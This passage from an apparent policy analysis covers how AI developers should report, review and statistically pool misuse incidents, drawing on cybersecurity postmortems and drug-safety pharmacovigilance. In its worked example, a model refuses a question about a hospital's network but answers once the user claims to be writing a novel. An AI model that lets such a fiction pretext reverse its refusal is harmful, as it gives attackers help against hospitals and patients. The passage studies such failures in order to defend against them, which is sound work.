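| Human reviews | Dismissed, restricted, banned or escalated; typical time to a decision | Shows how often the software is wrong and how long people wait |
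| Referrals | Country, type of threat, whether the danger seemed imminent | Shows where users' data goes |
| Outcomes | No danger found, medical help, arrest, charge, conviction, acquittal, unknown | Shows what the referrals led to |
| Known errors | Mistaken referrals, bans reversed on appeal, attackers whom staff had reviewed but not reported | Shows the harm from acting and from failing to act |

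A referral made in December can hardly have led to a conviction by January, so each report should update the outcome figures for earlier periods. Many outcomes will be unknown at first, because police often don't tell a company what happened. OpenAI should publish the number of unknowns anyway, since a high share would mean that nobody can say whether the referrals are working.

An arrest shouldn't count as proof that a referral was right. The Brazilian farmer's case would count as an arrest, although prosecutors still hadn't charged him three months later. Another reason to list mistaken referrals beside the total is that if the public judges a company only by how many people it reports, the company can improve its score by reporting more.

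A very small count for one country can identify someone. Developers can write "fewer than five" or combine the counts for neighbouring countries, but they should still list every country whose authorities received a user's data. That list matters most to people living under governments that punish dissent.

### Commercial motives

A company that publishes a threat report is also advertising. It is telling customers that it watches for criminals, and telling everyone that its models are powerful enough to interest spies. One security consultant described Anthropic's GTG-1002 report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic sells AI for defence, and recommended in the report that security teams use it.

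Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He offered no evidence of that intention in the remarks The Stack quotes, and he had an interest in the matter because Meta had released open models that competed with Anthropic's. The suspicion is still reasonable when a company publishes a frightening claim that nobody else can check.

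Some reports also concern the publisher's own business. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described China-linked accounts that stirred up opposition to data centres, which OpenAI needs. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* noted in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, all competitors, of covertly copying Claude's abilities. That accusation had outside support, since three US agencies had made a similar charge against Chinese AI companies earlier that week, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

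The motives for silence are at least as strong and much harder to see. If a developer admits that its model answered an attacker, plaintiffs can quote the admission, and customers may doubt the product. Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no other company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The others may have had no such cases, or they may have preferred not to mention them. A company that publishes looks worse than those that don't, which is a good reason to require every large developer to publish the same types of counts on the same dates.

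### A holding statement for the example case

A holding statement is a short text that a company prepares for use before it knows all the facts. The lead approves one at 14:00 on day 0 but doesn't publish it, because German police may not reach the user until around midnight. It is for use if the story gets out, for instance because hospital staff talk about the warning. If a reporter calls before the police have secured the user's devices, the lead tells the BKA first, so that officers can move sooner. The statement has exactly 100 words:

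> We have suspended a user who sought our model's help with a possible attack on an organisation's computer network. We reported the matter to police and warned the organisation because we believed lives could be at risk. We know of no successful intrusion. Our model refused some of the user's requests and answered others, and we are examining why. There may be an innocent explanation, and we are not presuming that the user committed a crime. We are withholding further details to protect the police investigation. We will publish an update within 30 days and correct any errors.

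The company's lawyers will want to cut the sentence about the model's answers more than any other in the public statement. It should stay, because saying only that "our model refused some requests" would be true but misleading.

| Left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| The hospital's name, and the fact that it is a hospital | Patients might avoid treatment, and other attackers might try the same network |
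| Germany and Canada | With the country, acquaintances might recognise the user and reporters might find the hospital |
| The user's name, age and motive | The user may be innocent, and the dead relative would identify the family |
| Quotations and the novel | Extracts could prejudice a trial, and the developer would be choosing them |
| What the model answered, and its version | Others could ask the same questions before the developer corrects the safeguard |
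| The second account and the business customer | The link is unproven, and a second user may still have evidence to delete |
| The police forces involved | The user could work out that officers are coming |
| The 50 days before the flag | The developer doesn't yet know why its systems took so long, but it owes the public an answer later |

If a patient dies on day 3, the statement is out of date and the lead withdraws it. The family should hear from the hospital or the police before the developer publishes anything about the death.

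If the developer has used the statement, it has to publish the promised update by day 30. If there is a prosecution, it can confirm the referral, explain which kind of safeguard failed and save the full report until after the trial. If the police have cleared the user, it should say publicly that the concern proved unfounded, without giving identifying details. If the police have cleared the user and the story never became public, the case should appear only in the next six-monthly count, under mistaken referrals.

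## Learning from cases: methods from cybersecurity and drug safety

By day 30 of the example, the police have either built a case against the user or cleared them. The developer still has to explain two things, because the next person who tries the same thing may get the same result. Its systems took 50 days to raise a flag, and the model refused a question about the hospital's network but answered it four minutes later, once the user had mentioned a novel.

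Cybersecurity teams learn mostly by examining individual incidents in detail. Drug regulators also compare thousands of reports, because a harm that looks like bad luck in one patient may be part of a national pattern. Collecting and analyzing reports of harm from medicines already in use is called pharmacovigilance.

### Reviewing a single case

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on running large online services, advises teams to decide in advance which kinds of incident will need a written review. Its examples include any loss of data and any failure of monitoring, which usually means that someone had to find the problem manually. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a monitoring failure is an attempted attack that it hears about from the police, a victim or the news. It should review every such case, every referral and every case in which the model gave useful help before anyone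 noticed. A developer that makes as many referrals as OpenAI would have to keep most reviews to a page or two.

The review starts with a timeline, which staff should build from the logs and the case file because memories are unreliable. One column records what happened and another records what staff knew at the time. Knowing that a case ended in a shooting can make messages that once seemed ambiguous look like clear warnings. The developer can test for this hindsight bias by mixing the original messages with nine similar cases and giving all ten to reviewers who don't know the outcome. If they rate the case as minor, as the original reviewer did, the fault is probably in the criteria rather than with the person who applied them.

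Arnold and Llerena list questions that a government should be able to answer about the Hugging Face hack, and most of them also apply to a misuse case. The questions include how long the company took to detect the breach, whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, how much effort was needed to stop the harm, and what the company still doesn't know. The last question is easy to leave out of a review, because a document with gaps looks unfinished.

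Google's chapter recommends a "blameless" review, in which investigators look for contributing causes without accusing any person or team. An employee who expects to be punished for dismissing a flag will write shorter notes next time, and the company will learn less. In a blameless review of the Tumbler Ridge case, investigators would spend little time on which manager made the final decision. They would ask why the rule required an attack to be imminent, why a disagreement among a dozen employees did not lead to an outside opinion, and why the system for catching banned users missed the second account. The case file should still record who decided what. If an employee deliberately broke a rule, for instance by leaking a user's chats, the company should deal with that separately.

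A candid internal review can hurt a developer in court, because plaintiffs can demand it as evidence. US law partly solves this problem for transport accidents by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from civil suits for damages. AI developers have no similar protection. Their lawyers may prefer to run the review themselves so that legal privilege covers it, but this can also keep its lessons from engineers and other companies. A reasonable compromise is to keep legal advice in a separate document and write the timeline and the list of repairs on the assumption that a court will read them.

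### Repairs, and a search for older cases

Most cases have several causes, and Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) argue in *Postmortem Action Items* that the action plan for such cases needs several parts. Each action needs an owner, a date and a test that shows whether it worked. In a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google criticises a sample review for its incomplete list of actions.

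Public promises also tend to lack deadlines and responsible people. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised, among other things, to better detect users who return after a ban and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags violence (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). The letter gives no deadline or responsible person for either. OpenAI may have set both internally, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done the work.

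A review of the example case might produce this list:

| What went wrong | Contributing causes | Action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag came after 50 days | Software scored each conversation separately, and several scores fell just below the threshold | Add a score that covers an account's past 60 days | Head of detection | Day 60 |
| The model answered after the user mentioned a novel | The safeguard gave no weight to the refusal four minutes earlier | Make earlier refusals count, then run 300 replays | Head of safeguards | Day 45 |
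| Staff read for 55 minutes before anyone copied the logs | Copying was a manual step that came after the rating | Save a snapshot whenever a reviewer opens a case | Logging engineer | Day 40 |
| Nobody at the developer could read the second account | The customer's contract didn't require it to keep records on request | Require preservation within an hour of a call | Head of business contracts | Day 90 |

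Even 300 refusals in a row wouldn't prove that the repair had worked, because the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a persistent attacker would get through on a service with millions of users.

The developer then has to look for other people who got past the same safeguard, as Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to do after Tumbler Ridge. In the example case, an investigator searches the past two years of flagged accounts for conversations in which the model refused a request, the user claimed within minutes to be writing fiction, and the model then answered. If the search finds 60 accounts, reviewers may conclude that 57 belong to writers and students, and rate the other three again as if they had just been flagged.

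A search limited to flagged accounts would have missed the German user if run on any of the first 49 days. Searching everyone's chats would catch more people, but it would mean examining the private writing of millions to test one theory. The developer can use software to count the matches without showing anyone the text, and have staff read only the matches that also contain hostile language about a real target.

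### What an outside reviewer adds

A company that reviews its own incident will find it easier to blame a classifier than a decision by its chief executive. For about three years the United States had an outside body that could examine such incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it was loosely modeled on the NTSB. Its members came from government and the private sector, and it completed three reviews.

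The most important case concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

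Microsoft would have had trouble producing some of these findings alone. The Board interviewed 20 organisations, including other cloud companies, and found that competitors had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also found that the State Department had caught the hackers with a log available only to customers who bought a more expensive licence. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logs to all customers at no extra charge.

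The Board also got Microsoft to correct a false statement. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published what it believed was the likely root cause. In November it admitted to the Board that the post was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would. Even then, Microsoft didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. For six months, other companies trying to learn from the case relied on a wrong explanation, and without an outside body asking questions they might have continued to.

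It is harder to show that the Board made anyone safer. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits it with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to order staff to put security above other priorities. Greene helped create the Board and later sat on it, so this isn't a neutral judgement, but the order followed the Board's report closely. The US cybersecurity agency's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (CISA, 2024) lists government actions as the "impact" of earlier recommendations, including a White House proposal that federal contractors report incidents quickly. The government might have made that proposal without them.

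In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. This ended their investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecoms networks. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the Board had taken a few years to settle how to run an investigation. A former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch. The executive order that created the Board is still in force, but *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the seats were still empty in November 2026. A board created by statute would be harder to close than one created by executive order, because abolishing it would normally take another law.

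The Board couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, and members often had to withdraw from a case because they had ties to the companies involved. The Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee complained that nothing guarded against conflicts of interest. Greene thinks the Board's closeness to CISA was perhaps its designers' biggest mistake. During the response to Salt Typhoon, victims worried that whatever they told CISA's responders would reach the Board.

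An AI developer could have the same worry if the people it calls for help on day 0 also judge its conduct on day 60. Greene therefore advises separating the two roles and starting a review only after the incident is over. Greene also wants a limited power to compel cooperation, which should rarely be needed once companies know it exists. The shortage of disinterested experts may be worse for AI than it was for cloud computing, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the companies that make them.

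### How drug safety judges cause

Modern drug safety monitoring grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative sold from the late 1950s caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors each saw one or two cases, and connecting them took years. Regulators now accept a report on very little evidence and judge the cause afterwards.

A valid report needs four elements, none of which the reporter has to prove: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected harm. "Identifiable" means only that there is good reason to think a real person exists, so an age and initials can be enough.

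For an attempted attack, the matching elements would be a target, a reporter, a model and an act of preparation or harm. The example case had all four within hours of the flag. The person who takes a drug is usually also the person it harms, but the German user and the hospital's patients are different people with opposing interests. A report therefore has to describe the user as well, which causes most of the privacy problems.

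Assessors then judge how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. The review article *Adverse drug reactions* lists the main evidence as timing, the pattern of illness, test results and rechallenge, which means giving the drug again. If a rash fades when a patient stops taking a pill (a dechallenge) and returns when the patient restarts it, the pill probably caused the rash. Doctors seldom restart a drug on purpose after a dangerous reaction.

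The Naranjo scale, a ten-question form from 1981, turns this reasoning into a score. It adds two points if the reaction returns when the patient is given the drug again, and one if the reaction improves after the patient stops taking it. It adds two points if there is no other plausible cause and subtracts one if there is. A total of nine or more makes the link "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

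The WHO-UMC system, used by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, has six categories and no score. ProductLife Group's *Causality Assessment Methods* notes that two assessors may read the criteria differently and that the categories give no numerical probability. Both are drawbacks, but a number would be worse for attempted attacks because nobody has the data to justify one.

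### Grading the model's contribution

Suspending an attacker's account is roughly like stopping a patient's drug. If the attacker's progress halts after a ban and resumes when they regain access, the model was probably important to the attack, though no developer should restore access to test this. The evidence is weaker than in medicine because a banned attacker may stop for fear of being caught, or may continue with another company's model.

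Researchers can estimate indirectly how much the model helped by giving volunteers a harmless version of the task in an isolated network and letting only half of them use the model. This would show how much the model helps people of similar skill, but not how much it helped a particular attacker.

Grading depends mainly on what the attacker could have done without the model. Besides checking whether the information was public, assessors need to ask whether this person would have found and understood it, whether they used it, and how much time the model saved them. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case addresses only whether the information was public. The suspect's search history might be better evidence than a list of websites where the information appeared.

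The WHO-UMC categories could translate like this:

| Category | For a drug | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the harm, and it stops when the patient stops the drug; it returns on rechallenge if doctors need that test | The attacker used the model's output, and the evidence rules out an equivalent source |
| Probable | The timing fits, the harm eases when the patient stops the drug, and another cause is unlikely | The attack closely follows the output, and another source is unlikely |
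| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could explain the harm | The attacker had the output but could have known or found the same thing |
| Unlikely | The timing is wrong, or another cause fits better | The attack used a different method, or began before the answer |
| Conditional | Assessors are waiting for more data | Somebody still has to examine logs or devices |
| Unassessable | The data are missing or contradictory, and nobody can improve them | The logs no longer exist |

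Assessors should grade separately whether the attack would have happened without the model and whether it would have been as fast or as large. In the GTG-1002 case, a state that wanted to attack those targets could presumably have found the team of about ten people that, by Anthropic's estimate, the model replaced. The model's role in whether the attack happened is therefore only "possible", but its role in the attack's speed and scale is at least "probable".

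If German police reach the user in the example case in time, there is no harm to grade, but the developer can still grade how likely it is that the model helped the user prepare. The user learned in general terms how hospitals protect themselves and may have learned which systems patients depend on. The user might have found both in a hospital's published documents, so the grade is "possible".

If a patient dies on day 3, the first grade has to be "conditional", because the hospital doesn't yet know how the intruder got in and the business customer hasn't produced its records of the second account. If those records contain a method that matches the intrusion, the grade rises to "probable". If the intruder used a password bought from criminals months earlier, it falls to "unlikely". If the customer has deleted its records and the police find nothing on the user's devices, the grade may become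 permanently "unassessable". The developer should then say publicly that the model's contribution can't be assessed, not just that it found no evidence of one.

These grades don't determine legal liability or whether the safeguard needs repair, because a model may have given dangerous help even if the person never used it.

### From one report to thousands

Reports can be pooled only if they use the same fields and terms. Drug companies send theirs in a standard electronic format and use a shared medical dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same harm. The format comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry.

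ICH guidance also sets the deadlines. During a clinical trial, a company has seven days to tell regulators about an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and eight more days to send a fuller report. It has 15 days to report other serious unexpected reactions. Once the drug is on sale, it generally has 15 days to report any serious unexpected reaction. This last period starts when the company has the four elements of a valid report, well before it has decided whether the drug caused the reaction. AI developers, by contrast, may first have to establish that an event meets a complicated legal definition.

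A drug reaction is "unexpected" if the official product information doesn't already describe it. An AI regulator could borrow this idea by asking for quick reports of new attack methods and a quarterly summary of familiar ones. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that some events may matter less once people thoroughly understand them.

The reports go into pooled databases. The WHO's database, VigiBase, began with ten countries in 1968 and now holds tens of millions of reports. Nobody can read them all, so analysts look for combinations of drug and harm that appear more often than expected from the rest of the database. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one of its simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

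Suppose a database for AI holds 6,400 reports of all kinds, including wrong medical advice, fraud and attempted attacks. The numbers here are invented:

| | Attempts to break into hospitals | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 5,970 | 6,000 |

The ratio compares the share of hospital cases among Model A's reports with the share among everyone else's:

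PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (12 / 400) / (30 / 6,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

Hospital intrusions make up six times as large a share of Model A's reports as of other models' reports. Drug-safety analysts often investigate further when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 32, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 3 to 12. But an analyst who compares 50 models across 100 types of attack makes 5,000 comparisons, and some will meet these thresholds by chance.

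### Why a ratio of 6 is only a signal

In drug safety, a signal is a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean that Model A is six times as dangerous, because the database contains only what people chose to report.

Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Under-reporting wouldn't change the ratio if every developer missed the same share of every type of case, but developers will miss different shares. Suppose that Model A's developer reports all its hospital cases and the others report only one in six of theirs. The others actually had 180 such cases, or 2.9 percent of a corrected total of 6,150, so the true ratio is about 1. Model A's developer looks six times worse than its competitors because it reported its hospital cases more fully.

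Publicity also distorts the figures. After a newspaper links Model A to a hospital attack, other hospitals will look for traces of Model A and report what they find. If nine of the 12 reports arrived only because of the story, removing them would leave three out of 391, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

The calculation also leaves out how many people use each model. Suppose Model A has 200 million users and the others have 300 million between them. Model A then has 0.06 reported hospital cases per million users, and the others have 0.1. Model A's rate is lower, but its ratio is 6 because its users report few problems of any other kind. Its developer could exploit this weakness by filing another 3,600 reports about trivial errors, which would reduce the share of hospital cases in Model A's reports to 0.3 percent and the ratio to 0.6 without any change in the model.

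The next step is to read the 12 reports to check whether the cases are separate. Police and the developer may both have reported the same attack, or one group may have used eight accounts. If the cases are separate, assessors can grade them and the developer can test whether its safeguard is weaker on questions about hospitals. Usage figures would help a great deal, and developers already have them.

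### What exists for AI

No pooled system of this kind exists for attempted attacks. The closest is the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors review each incident before adding it and then classify it in more detail. Its two classification schemes have 70 and 18 criteria, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The database's entry on Tumbler Ridge includes the full text of O'Leary's letter, so readers can easily check what OpenAI promised. But the database relies largely on published accounts, so it is unlikely to include a plot that police stopped without publicity.

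The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has a similar gap because it collects cases from news outlets, although the OECD plans to accept direct submissions. Perset and colleagues designed a common form for these submissions. They began with 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29, seven of them compulsory. The form has a category for hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm, so it can record a foiled plot.

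The form's compulsory questions cover the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The model's name and version, the date and the country are optional. A short form will attract more reports, but nobody can calculate a ratio for Model A if reporters don't have to name the model. The form also puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" in a single option, which groups careless users with attackers. For attempted attacks, an adapted form should require the model and the date, and list overreliance and intentional misuse separately. Perset and colleagues expect such changes and allow for them.

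Other recent work covers how to design the system around the form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices, starting with the policy's purpose and who submits reports. Its definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for when one country should bring others into an AI incident, and proposed a set. The example case involved three countries on its first day, and the developer had to decide for itself when to bring other countries in.

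Several proposals in the US Congress would create parts of a national system:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main gap for attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Senator Markey, September 2026) | An independent board with subpoena power reviews hacks by AI agents, including near misses, without assigning fault | Apparently leaves out shootings, bombings and poisonings |
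| ROOT CAUSE Act (Representatives Luttrell and Torres, November 2026) | A National Cyber and AI Investigations Board finds root causes and recommends prevention | Sits within CISA, which Greene saw as a problem for the old board |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer, 2026) | NIST runs a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in models | Collects flaws, and companies can stay silent |
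| Amendment to the defence bill (Senators Schiff and Banks, July 2026) | Exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information on certain AI security risks | Covers the gravest weapons and critical infrastructure, so probably not a shooting |

Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, writes that the five members of Markey's board would need Senate confirmation and that no more than three could come from one party. This would make the board harder to empty than its predecessor. The board would investigate hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, so a break-in at a Canadian hospital would probably fall outside its remit. Hanson reports that both board bills are in committee and will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January.

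The voluntary programme is the closest of the four to a drug-safety database. NIST would support the reporting, collection and tracking of flaws, in consultation with CISA, under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, compares the programme with the National Vulnerability Database, which lists weaknesses in ordinary software. The Schiff and Banks amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), could make companies less nervous about pooling cases. A company would still have to prove it had acted in good faith, and the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit a boycott.

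Aviation offers a model for confidential incident reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of near misses from pilots and controllers, removed their names and published the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A shared body for AI could likewise collect reports from developers, police and victims, and publish the patterns it finds without naming the user or, at first, the company.

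### Where the comparisons fail

Drug regulators can publish a signal early because the warning mostly helps patients. Publishing a signal about an AI model would also help attackers, who read threat reports. If a public table showed that Model A had a ratio of 6 for hospital intrusions, some attackers would open an account to use Model A that day. A body for AI should therefore treat a signal like a software flaw and give the developer a short time to make a repair before publishing.

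Because attackers adapt, it is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If reports of a harm fall after a drug leaves the market, the withdrawal is usually the reason. After a developer corrects a safeguard, however, reports may fall because attackers have given up, moved to another model, or learned to word their requests so that classifiers miss them. A developer that sees its flags drop by half should check with other companies and keep testing the safeguard before concluding that the repair worked.

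AI models also change too fast for these statistics. A tablet sold today usually has the same active ingredient as one sold ten years ago, so reports can accumulate for a decade. If Model A's developer releases a new version every month, the 12 hospital cases might be spread across six versions, with two for each, and none would reach the usual minimum of three. Analysts can group versions that have the same safeguards, but only if the developer discloses when the safeguards change. Regulators face a similar problem with vaccines and other biological products, so they ask for the batch number in each report, and a model's version number could serve the same purpose.

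Privacy is harder to protect in misuse cases than in medicine. A drug report can be useful with only an age, a sex, a drug and a diagnosis, but the evidence in a misuse case is what somebody wrote, sometimes about a dead relative. An acquaintance could recognise the story even with the name removed. The shared body should therefore receive coded answers by default. For the example case, these might be "hospital intrusion", "refusal reversed after claim of fiction", "no date given", the model version and the grade "possible". The developer would keep the conversations, under the legal hold if there is one, and an investigator would need a specific reason to see them.

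Coded answers make the system depend even more on the developer's honesty. Drug companies also report on their own products, but doctors and patients can report independently, and regulators can inspect the companies' files. An attacker won't report a successful request, and a victim usually can't tell which model the attacker used. In September 2026, as Johnson noted, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still largely controlled the investigation and the public account of their agents' hacks. They also set the terms on which outside evaluators worked.

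A shared body could check a developer's reports by drawing a small random sample of its closed cases each year and having cleared inspectors read the underlying logs. Suppose a developer closed 10,000 cases as harmless and inspectors read 200 of them. If they disagreed with four of those decisions, they would estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 cases were wrongly closed, although the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 500. No developer has published a better estimate. The inspectors would have to read 200 people's private conversations, and most of those people would have done nothing wrong.
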